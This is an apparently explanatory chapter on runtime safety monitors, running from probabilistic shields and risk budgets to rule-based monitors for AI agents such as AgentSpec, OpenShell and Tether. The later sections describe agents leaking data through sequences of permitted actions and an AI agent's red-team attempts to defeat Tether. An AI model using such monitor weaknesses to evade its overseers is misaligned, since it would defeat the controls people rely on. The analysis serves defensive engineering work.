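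Even an absolute limit on each step can permit a very high total risk. Suppose a controller makes ten decisions a second, and each one carries a failure probability of 0.0001. An hour contains 36,000 decisions. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{36{,}000} \approx 97\%.$$

Keeping the risk for the hour below 0.001 would require a limit of about 0.000000028 per decision. The hourly risk also depends on whether failures are independent. If a single hidden defect caused all the risk, so that either every decision failed or none did, the total would stay at 0.0001, but an engineer can't assume this without evidence.

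The earlier four-step example from Könighofer and colleagues has the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that the natural fix, a shield that limits the total risk and otherwise leaves the agent alone, is impossible in general. For every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state system in which no shield can both keep the limit and never interfere with an agent that respects it.

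The example amounts to a coin toss that sends an agent into one of two rooms. Each room offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the total risk may be at most 0.5. An agent that would choose the fatal action in the left room and the harmless one in the right room has a risk of exactly 0.5, so the shield should not intervene, and the same is true of an agent that would do the reverse. But a shield that permits the fatal action in both rooms also permits an agent that always dies. When an agent in the left room chooses the fatal action, the shield has no information about what that agent would have done in the right one.

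A shield must therefore divide the permitted risk between the rooms in advance. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then add choices from recorded runs as long as the worst permitted behaviour stays within the limit. The additions must wait until a run is over. If the shield changed during a run, it could add the fatal action in whichever room the coin led to. Each change would look acceptable on its own, but the agent would always die.

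The simpler shields in the same paper avoid this construction. An "optimistic" shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible in the room it didn't enter. It never interferes with an agent that respects the limit, but in the example it permits certain death. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about the other room and enforces the limit, but in the experiments it permitted only the actions that a shield with no tolerance for risk would permit.

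### A risk budget for the whole run

Feng and colleagues cap the total probability of error by giving each run a *safety budget*, for example one in a million. Each time the shield computes a new limit from measurements, it deducts from the budget the probability ε that this limit is wrong. When too little is left, the shield skips the new estimate and keeps its current limits.

The argument for the total is short. Let εₜ be the amount spent at step t, and suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the estimate at that step is wrong with probability at most εₜ. The probability that any estimate in the run is wrong is then at most the average total spent, and the total never exceeds the budget:

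$$P(\text{some estimate is wrong}) \le E\Big[\sum_t \varepsilon_t\Big] \le \varepsilon_{\text{total}}.$$

This requires the choice of measurements to be independent of their errors, though the errors may depend on each other. Feng and colleagues therefore forbid selecting readings by their values. If all the estimates are right and the model's other assumptions hold, the shield's proof rules out a failure.

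The controller that makes 36,000 decisions an hour would use up a budget of 0.001 in ten decisions if each added a risk of 0.0001. After that, the shield could permit only actions that add no risk. Feng and colleagues' design allows this because the train can always fall back on full braking under the limits it already has. A system whose safest action still carries some risk would need to reserve part of the budget for that action.

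When errors are normally distributed, the margin grows slowly as ε shrinks. If the train's shield uses its whole budget of one in a million on a single estimate, the margin is 4.75σ. If it divides the budget evenly over 36,000 estimates, each gets about 3 in 100 billion, and the margin grows to about 6.6σ. So the train can update its limits ten times a second for an hour with a margin only 38% larger. The software decides how to divide the budget, and it can learn to do this the same way it learns to drive.

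These tiny probabilities depend on the far tail of the normal distribution, where almost nobody has data. Under the model, a reading errs by more than 6.6σ about once in 36 billion measurements, but the faulty air data unit on the Qantas Airbus produced a burst of large errors in one flight. For such a sensor, the probabilities in the budget would be wrong even if the arithmetic were correct.

The budget also makes the shield stricter than necessary. In the two-room example, the fatal action has a risk of 1 for an agent that is already inside, which exceeds a budget of 0.5. The shield therefore blocks the action in both rooms, although permitting it in one would have been acceptable. To avoid this conservatism, Könighofer and colleagues decided not to count risks the agent had already survived. For a catastrophic failure, the conservatism seems worth accepting, because the alternative limits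 the risk of each decision but not of the whole run.

### Certificates that a monitor can test

Another approach is to prove a bound on the risk of the whole run before it starts, then monitor whether the proof still applies to the system. For systems with random disturbances, the proof can use a *barrier certificate*, a function B of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and on average does not rise from one step to the next. Unlike the barrier function h for the braking car, B is large near danger.

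A *supermartingale* is a quantity that does not rise on average. By *Ville's inequality*, a supermartingale that is never negative and starts at m has a probability of at most m/c of ever reaching a level c. This is because if we stop the process as soon as it reaches c, its average is still at most m, and the runs that reached c contribute at least c times their probability to that average. For a barrier certificate B, this means a run starting with B = 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching an unsafe state.

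B may rise on average if a program learned it from data or if the surroundings have changed since the proof. Cao and colleagues test for this while the system runs, and *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a broader class of certificates. Both use a method that resembles betting, in which the monitor keeps a number called its wealth, starting at 1. The monitor sets a stake before each step. Its wealth then grows if the certificate rose more than it should have, and shrinks if the certificate rose less or fell. If the certificate is valid, no rule for setting the stakes can make the wealth grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the wealth reaches 1/α with probability at most α.

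Such a monitor is *anytime-valid*, meaning it can check the wealth at every step and still keep the probability of a false alarm below α over the whole run. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated independently at every step for an hour, would almost certainly raise a false alarm.

Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot that approaches a target in small steps but slips back on a quarter of them. The certificate is the robot's distance to the target, which should fall by a set amount on average. Each slip scores 3/4 and each forward step scores −1/4, so the average score is zero. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If a steeper slope raises the chance of slipping to one half, the wealth typically grows by about 10% per step and passes 20, the threshold for α = 5%, after about 32 steps.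 If the chance rises only to 30%, even the best constant stake needs about 470 steps, because of the lower bound on detection delay described in the previous section.

### False alarms bounded, misses not

The 5% limits how often the monitor raises an alarm while the certificate is valid, not how often a failure occurs without an alarm. Cao and colleagues state that their monitor tests for evidence against the certificate and does not predict entry into an unsafe state.

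Even a run that heads straight into danger can provide too little evidence to trigger an alarm. Suppose B starts at 0.1 and rises at every step until it reaches 1 and the system fails. Cao and colleagues limit the stake to 1/B to keep the wealth from becoming negative. In this run, the wealth can then grow by at most the same factor as B, so it is at most 10 when the system fails. The threshold for α = 5% is 20, so the monitor raises no alarm. It is correct not to reject the certificate here, because the certificate allowed up to 10% of runs to fail and one failed run cannot refute that at the 5% level.

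A monitor can also raise an alarm when the system stays safe. Cao and colleagues added a disturbance to one simulated system that made its certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, although none of the runs left the safe region. The alarms were justified with respect to the certificate, but they would have seemed false to an operator.

Giacobbe and colleagues measured how often their monitors detect an invalid certificate. They compared three rules for setting the stake, which weight all past observations equally, favour recent observations, or favour observations from similar states. Every monitor had a 5% limit on false alarms, and each setting had 50 runs.

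| System and fault | Equal weights | Recent | Similar states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback controller, 5% weaker | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Feedback controller, 20% weaker | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Building, 8% heating loss | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 34 |

Each entry is the number of runs in which the monitor raised an alarm. When the controller was only 5% weaker, the certificate was invalid throughout every run, yet each monitor missed more than half of the runs. Some detections also came late, with a median delay in the last row of 28,507 observations, or about 48 minutes at ten observations a second. The limit on false alarms holds in all five rows and doesn't indicate which row a given system belongs to.

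Giacobbe and colleagues do prove a bound on misses under an extra assumption. If the average score is at least ε at every step, a suitable stake raises an alarm within N steps with probability at least 1 − γ, provided that

$$N \ge \frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\rho\gamma}.$$

Here δ is the limit on false alarms and ρ is the wealth available when the violation begins. For the robot that slips half the time, ε is 0.25. With δ and γ both at 5% and ρ = 1, the bound is 767 steps. If the robot slips 30% of the time, ε is 0.05 and the bound is about 19,200 steps. An engineer who can show that every dangerous change is at least this strong and lasts at least this long gets a limit on missed invalid certificates, but preventing a failure also requires the alarm to come before it.

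### A robot arm with a protective stop

Cao and colleagues also connected their monitor to a robot arm controlled by a large learned model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. They injected six faults, such as rotating the commanded direction or pushing the hand with a constant force, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its brakes.

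Three shapes were tried for the alarm threshold over the 300 steps of a run. A threshold that starts low makes early alarms more likely, but Ville's inequality then gives a weaker limit on false alarms.

| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs (of 180 with faults) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No stop | – | 83 |
| Starts high, then falls | 10% | 65 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 |
| Starts low, then rises | 27% | 19 |

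The low starting threshold prevented most of the exits, and the monitor raised no alarm in the runs without faults, but 19 runs were still unsafe. Many of the misses came from a few combinations of task and fault, such as the drawer with the strongest push, where the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor could collect enough evidence. An average miss rate over all six faults would hide how poorly the monitor protects in these cases.

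Stopping the robot prevented 64 of the 83 unsafe runs but didn't help it complete more tasks. It completed 12 of the 180 tasks without the monitor and 10 with it. After Cao and colleagues used the recorded runs to correct the model's movements, the robot completed 101 tasks, and only one run was unsafe.

The limit on false alarms applies to each run separately, because the wealth resets to 1 when a new run starts. With a limit of 5% per run, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent runs could be as high as 99%. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted total among the runs, much as Feng and colleagues divide the safety budget among estimates. To keep the total for 100 runs at 5%, each run gets 0.05%, and the wealth has to reach 2,000 instead of 20 to trigger an alarm. The robot that slips half the time would then typically trigger an alarm after about 82 steps instead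 of 32, and the monitor would miss any failure between those two points.

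## Proving the monitor's code, and rule-based monitors for AI agents

A correct threshold doesn't help if the program that applies it contains a bug. Suppose the braking monitor computes the stopping distance v²/(2b) in whole metres and rounds down. At 15 m/s the car needs 22.5 m to stop, but the monitor starts braking 22 m from the obstacle, so the car hits it at √(15² − 2 · 5 · 22) ≈ 2.2 m/s.

To rule this out, an engineer has to prove that the code always computes the verdict its specification defines. The engineer also has to show that the monitor finishes in bounded time and doesn't disturb the system it watches.

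### Monitors generated by NASA's Copilot

Copilot is a NASA framework for writing monitors for aircraft and other safety-critical systems. The engineer writes a rule as a formula over streams, such as the sequence of distance readings, and Copilot translates it into C code. According to Goodloe, every such rule compiles to a monitor that needs constant time and constant memory. The monitor therefore can't get stuck in a loop or slow down as a flight goes on, and an engineer can set aside a fixed amount of time for it in the reaction-time budget. That amount depends on the processor and on whether the operating system runs the monitor when it should.

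The translation could introduce errors, so Copilot's toolchain also generates annotations that a separate tool, Frama-C, uses to verify the C code. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, can then compile the C code to assembly.

Copilot monitors sample the host program's variables through shared memory to avoid disturbing the host. Many other frameworks insert instructions into the host program, which can change its timing and may force the manufacturer to certify it again. A monitor can miss a change between two samples, so the Copilot group relies on scheduling analysis and experiments to choose the sampling rate. Goodloe reports that this works very well on real-time operating systems, but makes no strong claim for less specialised ones.

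On aircraft, an operating system that follows the ARINC 653 standard can give the monitor its own memory and time slots, so the host keeps running if the monitor crashes or misses a deadline. But several working monitors could still trigger conflicting corrections. Ideally, a theorem would show that adding the monitors never harms the host, but the group had not yet developed a general theory of this kind.

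### Checking the rule itself

A rule may be translated perfectly and still be wrong. Goodloe gives the example "maintain five meters distance from any object in the vehicle path", which is precise but may not be what the safety expert wanted. The braking car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, so this rule would be far too weak for it.

One safeguard is to prove properties that a correct rule ought to have. Goodloe does this for a rule that keeps two aircraft at least D = 5 nautical miles apart. Let s be the position of one aircraft relative to the other, and v its relative velocity after a planned manoeuvre. The number ε is 1 or −1, depending on which side they pass. The rule accepts the manoeuvre if

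$$s \cdot v \;\ge\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{s \cdot s - D^2}}{D}\,\det(s,v) \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon \det(s,v) \le 0,$$

where det(s, v) = s_x v_y − s_y v_x. Aircraft that satisfy this and fly straight either move apart or pass each other at a distance of at least D. At 13 nautical miles, for example, the square root is 12. If the aircraft are approaching, their relative course then has to point at least arctan(5/12), or about 23 degrees, to one side of a direct hit.

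The Copilot group used the automated solver Z3 to prove several properties of this rule. One is that the verdict stays the same if the two aircraft swap roles, which reverses both s and v. This matters because each aircraft may run its own monitor.

Two of the other properties look wrong as printed. The first is "if v and w both satisfy the rule, then v satisfies it", which is true of any rule. The conclusion was probably meant to be that the sum of v and w satisfies the rule, which is also true. The second is that no velocity satisfies the rule for both values of ε. This is false for two aircraft flying directly away from each other, because det(s, v) is then zero and the rule is satisfied for both values. The property does hold for aircraft that are getting closer, so the proof may have used an assumption that the paper leaves out. Neither error makes the monitor unsafe, but a solver would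 accept the first property, and only a human reader would notice that it is trivial.

### VeriPhy and what remains trusted

Copilot starts from a rule, so a separate argument has to connect the rule to safety, whereas VeriPhy starts from a proof that a model of the physical system is safe. *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (2020) describes VeriPhy as a verified pipeline that automatically turns such models into controller executables, with verified monitors to establish safety at runtime. ModelPlex generates the monitors. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* says that a chain of theorem provers verifies the resulting executable. This removes most of the mismatch between formula and code that caused the rounding error.

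We still have to trust some parts of the system, which engineers call the *trusted base*. If one of them is wrong, the proof no longer guarantees what the system will do.

| Trusted part | What the proof takes for granted | What can support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | The rule or model describes the real danger | Expert review, and proofs of properties the rule should have |
| Sensors | Readings are correct within the stated error | Redundant sensors that vote |
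| Compiler and proof tools | They translate and check correctly | A verified compiler, or a small proof checker |
| Hardware and operating system | Instructions run correctly and on time | Replicated processors, and separate partitions |

The Copilot group tested the voting with injected faults and in flight. Its monitors exchanged readings from redundant sensors and took a majority vote, so that the system could tolerate one faulty part that sent different values to different computers. The design still assumes that no more than one such fault occurs at a time.

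### Agents that call tools

Engineers now also build rule-based monitors for AI agents. A language model works through a task by making *tool calls*, which are requests to run a command, send a message or transfer money. The state consists of files, accounts and messages instead of distances and speeds. The monitor checks each proposed call against its rules before the call takes effect. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one commercial example, an Amazon service that blocks calls that violate a company's policies.

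Monitoring an AI agent is in one way easier than protecting a car, because the monitor can usually hold an action such as a bank transfer until the check is complete, much as Ligatti and colleagues' edit automaton held back the sale of apples. Defining the danger is harder. No formula like the one for braking distance, v²/(2b), determines which files are sensitive or which payments are mistakes, so people have to write this into the rules.

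Computer security has an old name for a component that checks every request, the *reference monitor*. A US Air Force study led by James Anderson made the idea influential in 1972. A reference monitor must be always invoked, so that no action takes effect without a check. It must be tamper-proof, so that the program under control can't alter it or its rules. It must also be verifiable, which means simple enough for complete analysis and testing. The guarantee for an agent then has the familiar conditional form:

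$$\text{always invoked and tamper-proof and correct verdicts} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no executed call breaks a rule.}$$

Engineers can establish the third premise because the monitor is verifiable. To get from "no call breaks a rule" to "no catastrophe", they also need to assume that the rules forbid every catastrophic call.

OpenShell, NVIDIA's system for running agents in isolation, shows how design can support the first two premises. It places a supervisor outside the agent's workload and routes all network access through it. The supervisor also keeps the real service credentials and inserts them only after the checks have passed. This separation is good engineering, but the premises are still assumptions about how the system is installed and configured.

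### AgentSpec's rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has three working parts:

- The trigger is the event that activates the rule. It can be a proposed action, a change of state or the end of the task.
- The check is a list of conditions. If all of them are true, the agent has violated the rule.
- The enforcement is the response. AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider its plan.

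The introductory example concerns a request to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is a transfer, the check is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. A transfer to the son goes through, while a transfer to a new colleague also called Bob needs confirmation.

The paper defines precisely what rules do, but it doesn't prove that they keep an agent safe. The conditions are ordinary Python functions that the user or a language model writes, so nothing guarantees that they are correct or even that they finish. The definitions also don't require the replacement action to satisfy the other rules. A post-shield, by contrast, chooses its replacement from the actions that the safety game has shown to be safe. The "strong safety guarantees" that Wang and colleagues mention are therefore experimental results, from three domains:

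| Domain | Test cases | Hand-written rules | Rules written by OpenAI's o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running code | 25 kinds of risk, 30 instructions each | 333 of 422 programs flagged | 87.26% of risky cases flagged |
| Household robot | Ten kinds of hazard, plus safe tasks | No hazardous task completed | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
| Driving | Eight scenarios | Every run lawful | Violations prevented in five of eight scenarios |

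In the first domain, the agent received 750 risky instructions and refused many of them. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper's "over 90%" matches the figure without two categories in which the agent ran code that didn't contain the requested flaw, which is 333 of 364, or 91.5%.

Acting as the user, the authors inspected the flagged programs, let 58 through as harmless and stopped the other 275. Of the 31 unflagged programs in the remaining categories, 22 were in the side-channel vulnerability category, where the rule flagged only three of 25. As with the robot arm's faults in the previous section, one category had very little protection despite the higher average.

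Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the same 25 risks. The result is good evidence that simple rules can recognise dangers their writers had in mind, but much weaker evidence of how they handle dangers nobody has described.

The robot experiment used simulated household tasks. Without AgentSpec, the agent completed 79% of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things and 29% of those that created a fire hazard. With AgentSpec, it completed no hazardous tasks in any category, although in one category it had completed none before either. One rule, which covered 96 of the 250 hazardous cases, stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. The rules only slightly reduced the share of safe tasks completed, from 58.6% to 54.3%. A list like this works well when every object is identified correctly,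 as in the simulator, but a robot using a camera in a real kitchen may misidentify some objects.

### "100% compliance" in driving

The driving tests used Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, in eight scenarios from an earlier project called FixDrive. Two scenarios involved collisions and two involved traffic lights. The others concerned a blocked fast lane, speed in fog or rain, a congested junction, and a stationary vehicle that the car had failed to overtake. With AgentSpec, every run obeyed the rules in all eight. Wang and colleagues don't state how many runs they made per scenario, so the 100% has no known denominator beyond the eight scenarios. (The next section works out how little a clean record of that size can exclude.)

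The rules also came from FixDrive, which was designed to repair violations in scenarios like these, so the result seems to show only that AgentSpec can express and apply known repairs. The collision rule triggers when the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 m and then increases the distances that Apollo's planner keeps, but the planner still has to drive the car. If a car travelling at 20 m/s started braking only when this rule triggered, and slowed at 5 m/s², it would hit a stationary vehicle at √(20² − 2 · 5 · 10) ≈ 17 m/s.

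### Rules written by a language model

Writing rules by hand takes effort, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, then a leading language model, write them. For the robot, the recall was 70.96%, so the rules missed about 29% of the hazardous cases. Elsewhere the paper says the rules caught 95.56% of risky cases, which would make that figure the recall, but the errors it describes fit 70.96% better. One rule about misplacing a lit candle never checked whether the robot was holding one. Another did not flag putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. Other rules were too strict, including one that banned pouring altogether.

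In the driving tests, the machine-written rules failed in both traffic-light scenarios. In fog or rain, they limited the speed only in the fast lane. These errors were in the specification, so the car would still have broken the law even if AgentSpec had been proved to enforce each rule perfectly. Newer models may write better rules, but this still has to be tested.

AgentSpec's condition checks add little delay. They took 2.83 ms on average for the code agent, whose tasks took 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 ms for the robot. Unlike Copilot's constant-time result, these averages give no upper limit, and asking a user or a language model can take much longer. A longer delay could matter for a car, though it hardly matters for a bank transfer.

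### What a proof about a policy covers

As agents work for longer, they ask for more permissions, and a human reviewer may struggle to see what each change allows. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, introduces a way to reason about such changes in OpenShell, which builds on earlier proofs about access policies at Amazon Web Services. The basic query asks about *containment*, that is, whether a new policy allows anything that the old one did not. The solver looks for a request x that satisfies

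$$\text{New}(x) \text{ and not } \text{Old}(x).$$

Suppose the old policy lets an agent read from a code-hosting site, and the new one permits every kind of request to that site. The solver finds a write request that only the new policy allows, which shows the reviewer what has changed. If no request is allowed by the new policy but not by the old one, the new policy grants nothing extra. This conclusion covers every possible request because the solver works with formulas instead of listing requests one by one.

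The proof compares the new policy with the old one, and it doesn't establish that the old one was sensible. It also depends on OpenShell applying the policy as written. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes the general point that "a checked proof only verifies its own model and spec". Tolmach and Klaus think AI has made proofs so much easier to produce that the bottleneck is now choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

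Another limit is that OpenShell's policy check covers only single actions, according to *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026). An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and permission to send a report, but leak data by doing the first and then the second. To enforce Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file, a monitor must remember earlier actions. NVIDIA seems to be moving in this direction. According to *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026), OpenShell is adopting Amazon's policy language Cedar, partly because an algorithm can always determine whether one Cedar policy contains another, and partly as a step towards rules about the order of events.

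### Tether

Tether, which researchers at Google DeepMind and two universities published in November 2026, is a monitor with such a memory. It protects against coding agents that run arbitrary commands on a computer. The text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do, so Tether first runs the command in an isolated copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's operating-system calls and translates them into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

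The memory consists of labels. In the simplest case, each file has a confidentiality level on the scale Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret, and a copy inherits the level of its source. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that may upload public files only:

| Step | Action | Level of the report afterwards | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Upload the report | Public | Allow |
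| 2 | Copy the confidential inventory into the report | Sensitive | Allow |
| 3 | Upload the report | Sensitive | Deny |

Steps 1 and 3 are the same command, so a monitor that judged each command separately would have to allow both or block both. Because labels pass from copy to copy, the rule also works if the data goes through ten intermediate files.

### What Tether's proof covers

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean and proved several general facts about it, including that adding a permissive rule can never cancel an existing rule's denial and that the order of the rules doesn't matter. The definition used in the proofs is also the program that runs, which leaves less room for translation errors than a separate implementation would. They suggest that a faster version could use a language such as Rust, with tests comparing it to the Lean version. Those tests would then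 be part of the evidence that the running monitor is correct.

They also proved seven safety statements about the 24-rule policy in their experiments. One is that an agent starting without secret data never receives any. The core of the argument is an induction like the one for shields. Let T be the highest level of anything the agent has seen so far.

1. At the start, T is at most Sensitive. This is an assumption.
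2. Only two of the eleven actions can raise T, reading a resource and receiving data from the network. Each replaces T with the higher of T and the level of the new data.
3. The policy denies both actions if the new data is Secret. After any allowed action, T is therefore still at most Sensitive.

This holds for runs of any length. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checked every step, so nobody needs to trust the language model.

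The proof covers abstract actions, and Sistla and colleagues state that the translation between these and the real actions the computer executes is unproved. If the translation left out a read, T would be too low, and step 3 would apply to a state that the agent isn't in. The translation is conservative. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data flowed between them, even if it didn't.

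To test the translation, the researchers generated random chains of file operations whose correct abstract actions were known, ran them in technically different ways, and compared the resulting verdicts and labels. They also had an AI agent try to defeat the monitor in ten tasks. The tests exposed errors, which the researchers fixed, and the agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions. This evidence is useful but covers only the operations that the generator and the agent tried.

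The rest of the trusted base includes the operating-system kernel, the recording of system calls, the isolated file system, the network proxy, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime. Sistla and colleagues proved that a denied action leaves the labels unchanged, but it leaves the real files unchanged only if the isolation software works correctly. The initial labels are trusted too. If someone labels the inventory Public, the agent can upload it even though every theorem still holds.

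### Tether's measurements

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code that uses a language model to judge commands. They replayed recorded agent runs from two collections of computer-administration and programming tasks. They ran Auto Mode with its default rules and again with Tether's policy written into its instructions.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
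| --- | --- | --- |
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Tether clearly did best on the harmful runs. On the harmless ones, Auto Mode with the policy did slightly better overall, and in the larger collection it blocked 1.7% while Tether blocked 5.0%. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files and seven from contact with undeclared websites. The policy was arguably meant to block both. The other 17 came from broad searches that opened confidential files, which Tether has to treat as reading them.

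Two choices may make the figures look better than they would in deployment. The 344 and 1,590 runs include only those in which Tether could observe and model every action. The researchers also refined the policy by repeatedly testing it on benchmark runs, so the test wasn't fully independent of the design. However, they set the labels and permissions for each task without using any information about the attacks.

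Some harm, such as a bad change to a program the agent is allowed to edit, cannot be detected from files and network connections alone. Sistla and colleagues count 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other as requiring a judgement about content, which they consider beyond any formal monitor. They suggest adding a language-model classifier that translates content into abstract actions. The theorems would then apply to those runs too, on the further assumption that the classifier is right.

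## What a record of zero failures shows

In Wang and colleagues' tests of AgentSpec, a simulated car obeyed the rules in every run of eight driving scenarios, which they call 100% compliance. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a system that fails one time in ten has a 43% chance of passing eight independent tests.

### The bound after n clean trials

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have a chance of only 5%:

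$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

When n is large, p is small and ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about −ln(0.05)/n, or roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Clean trials | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 31.2% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

Taneja and Weber (2026) warn in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that these limits are easy to misread. After ten clean trials, 25.9% is the highest failure rate that the data cannot rule out, not the chance that the eleventh trial fails. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally plausible beforehand, that chance would be 1/12, or 8.3%. Under the same assumption, the chance that n clean trials are followed by n more is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is only slightly more than half unless n is small. After ten clean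 trials, the chance of at least one failure in the next ten is therefore about 48%.

### How many trials AgentSpec had

Wang and colleagues took their scenarios and rules from *FixDrive* (2025), which repeated each experiment 20 times to average out randomness in the simulator. Such repeats show only how reliably a rule works in a scenario that the engineers have already chosen. For one scenario, 20 clean runs give an upper limit of 13.9% on the failure rate. Eight scenarios with 20 clean runs each would make 160 runs, for which the formula gives a limit of 1.9%, but that limit would not apply to new scenarios. For those, there are at most eight trials, which give a limit of 31%. The eight scenarios test only six requirements, because two concern collisions and two concern traffic lights. If the paired scenarios always succeed or fail together, there are only six independent trials, and the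 limit rises to 39%.

Even these figures are generous, since they assume randomly drawn scenarios and rules written without knowledge of them. *FixDrive* had a language model propose 20 repairs for each scenario, tested them in that same scenario, and counted a repair as successful only if the car then broke no rule. Between 15% and 100% of the proposals succeeded, depending on the scenario. *FixDrive* reports the pass rate for the successful repairs, so it had to be 100%. AgentSpec then enforced these repairs in the same eight scenarios, where they had already passed. Its result therefore includes no independent trials of how well the rules work in new situations, and can't rule out any failure rate there.

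### Three billion hours

If a continuously running system fails at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failure is e^{−λt}. This chance falls to 5% at t ≈ 3/λ.

| Failure rate to support, per hour | Failure-free hours | With one system | With 1,000 systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
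| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The last row matches a real requirement for some safety-critical systems, fewer than one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that such requirements prompted their best-known paper on the subject.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli worked through an even stricter case, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, which is more than a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

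They also considered a way around this, in which engineers repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The 23rd would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so at ten inputs a second it would take 340,000 years to find.

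Testing faster than real time works only for systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second, they need about 1.3 years. This could suit a protection system that rarely has to act, provided that the test inputs resemble real emergencies. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so testing it this way would save little time.

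Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on how independently the redundant parts fail. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers often make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

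Testing can't easily establish independence either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting a century would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low. Engineers can make the same mistake when they multiply a controller's failure rate by its monitor's miss rate.

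Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot settle whether redundancy or formal verification produces the more reliable system at these levels. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also considered structural models and informal arguments from good engineering practice. They found that each kind of evidence has limits, and that combining them would support stronger claims, though still not strong enough.

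### Miles without a fatality

Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock used the rule of three to calculate that a self-driving car needs 3/(1.09 · 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, fatality-free miles to support the claim that it is at least as safe. They concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens and sometimes hundreds of years to do so.

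*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines road-test results with what engineers know before the tests. In its method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some strict target ε, rather than a complete set of prior beliefs. The method then finds, among all prior beliefs compatible with that statement, the one that gives the least support to the safety claim.

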